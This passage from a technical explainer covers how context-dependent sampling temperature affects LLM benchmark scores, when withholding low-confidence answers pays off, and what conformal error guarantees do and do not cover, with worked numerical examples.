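where 0.9 is (1 + 0.8)/2. The final temperature is an average over the five axes, with more weight for those that fit the prompt clearly. The table gives scores on AgentSense (reaching goals in simulated social situations), AlpacaEval (win rate on open-ended requests) and GSM8K.

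| Temperature | AgentSense | AlpacaEval | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set by context | 80.2% | 30.0% | 65.3% |
| Set by entropy (EDT) | 76.7% | 25.6% | 69.1% |
| 0 (greedy) | 75.8% | 22.9% | 77.2% |
| 0.7 | 78.0% | 25.7% | 69.1% |
| 1.0 | 76.9% | 23.4% | 62.4% |

The method's lead over a fixed temperature of 0.7 is statistically significant on AlpacaEval but not on AgentSense. Even on AlpacaEval, the method chose only temperatures between 0.77 and 1.01, and the only fixed value Kong and Lin tested in that range was 1.0. A constant temperature of 0.85 might therefore have achieved part of the gain.

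On school mathematics, the method scored almost 12 points lower than greedy decoding. It classed only 5% of the problems as rigorous and chose temperatures of about 0.82 to 0.88. Kong and Lin acknowledge that the method suits prompts with a recognizable social setting, and they suggest using a different decoding rule for other tasks.

*Test-Time Calibration for Parallel Sampling in LLM Reasoning* (2025) learned a temperature for each MATH-500 problem, with higher values for harder problems. This is consistent with the GSM8K result, because the method samples many attempts in parallel and can benefit from variety among them.

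### Declining to answer

A program can also withhold answers whose confidence is below a threshold. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 70 right, and the program withholds 20 answers, 15 of which are wrong. Of the remaining 80 answers, 65 are right, so accuracy rises from 70% to 81%, but the program also withholds five right answers. Withholding 20 answers at random would leave accuracy at 70% on average, and a perfect measure of uncertainty would raise it to 87.5%.

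Whether this is worthwhile depends on the cost of an error. If a right answer is worth 1 point and a wrong one costs c points, answering everything scores 70 − 30c and using the threshold scores 65 − 15c. The threshold is better if c is more than 1/3. More generally, an answer with probability p of being right is worth giving if

p > c / (1 + c)

If the penalty for a wrong answer is three times the reward for a right one, the model should answer only when its probability of being correct is above 75%. This rule requires calibrated confidence scores; it is not enough for the scores to rank answers well.

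When Lamb and colleagues had Qwen reject its least confident answers, accuracy rose faster with the tuned temperature than with the fixed ones. This advantage appeared after few rejections on SQuAD but mainly after many on TriviaQA. Because the ten samples used to measure confidence could also be used to pick an answer by majority vote, a fair test of abstention compares it with majority voting rather than with a single greedy answer. Lamb and colleagues use the samples for both purposes, taking the answer from the group with the highest confidence. This slightly raised the AUROC on TriviaQA, from 0.849 to 0.853 at the tuned temperature.

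The decoding rule affects which answers an uncertainty threshold rejects, even without random sampling. In *Decoding Uncertainty*, Hashimoto, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2025) measured how much rejecting the most uncertain answers improves the average quality of the rest. Their score is 100 if uncertainty ranks the answers perfectly by quality, and it can be negative if better answers look more uncertain. With sequence probability as the uncertainty measure, a Llama 3 model averaged 23.6 under greedy decoding and 14.0 under beam search. Contrastive search, which discourages repetition, scored 24.0 and also beat greedy decoding on two other models, by no more than a point. On programming problems, the Llama 3 model scored −30.8 under greedy decoding, so a threshold would tend to reject working programs before faulty ones.

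### What a conformal guarantee covers

Conformal methods set the threshold so that a stated error rate holds however good or bad the confidence score is. Suppose a researcher sorts 99 wrong answers from the model from lowest to highest confidence, and lets the program give a new answer only if its confidence is higher than the 90th. If the next wrong answer comes from the same source as these 99, its confidence is equally likely to take any of the 100 possible ranks (ignoring ties), so it has a 10% chance of passing the threshold.

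The same reasoning can produce a set of answers that contains the right one at least 90% of the time, provided the right answer is among the candidates. The set may need to be large when the model's uncertainty is high.

The guarantee is that at most 10% of wrong answers pass. It doesn't limit the share of passing answers that are wrong. If 30 of 100 answers are wrong, about three of those pass. With a confidence score unrelated to correctness, about seven of the 70 right answers also pass, so 30% of the passing answers are wrong. If a good score lets 60 right answers pass, about 5% of the passing answers are wrong. The 10% limit applies to an average over questions and possible calibration sets, so the rate can be much higher for one subject and lower for another.

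All this assumes exchangeability, meaning that the old and new cases could swap places without changing their joint probability. Applying the threshold to another kind of question, or changing the model or the decoding rule, can violate this assumption. In the example with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, a program that rejects answers with an entropy above 0.4 nats would reject the answer at temperature 1 and accept it at 0.5. Grover suggests that answers from instruction-tuned models are more likely to be right if their mean log-probability is above −0.5, which corresponds to a typical token probability of about 0.61. That suggestion comes from short arithmetic answers, and there is no reason to expect the same cut-off to suit long explanations.

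Recalibrating does not always take much data. Hayes and colleagues trained a model called Pinocchio to judge answers, and 100 marked answers were enough to correct most of its miscalibration on unfamiliar models. Moving the threshold will not help if the new questions also change the order of the scores, as they did for the hidden-state classifiers that Srey and colleagues tested. In that case, a different measure of uncertainty is needed.
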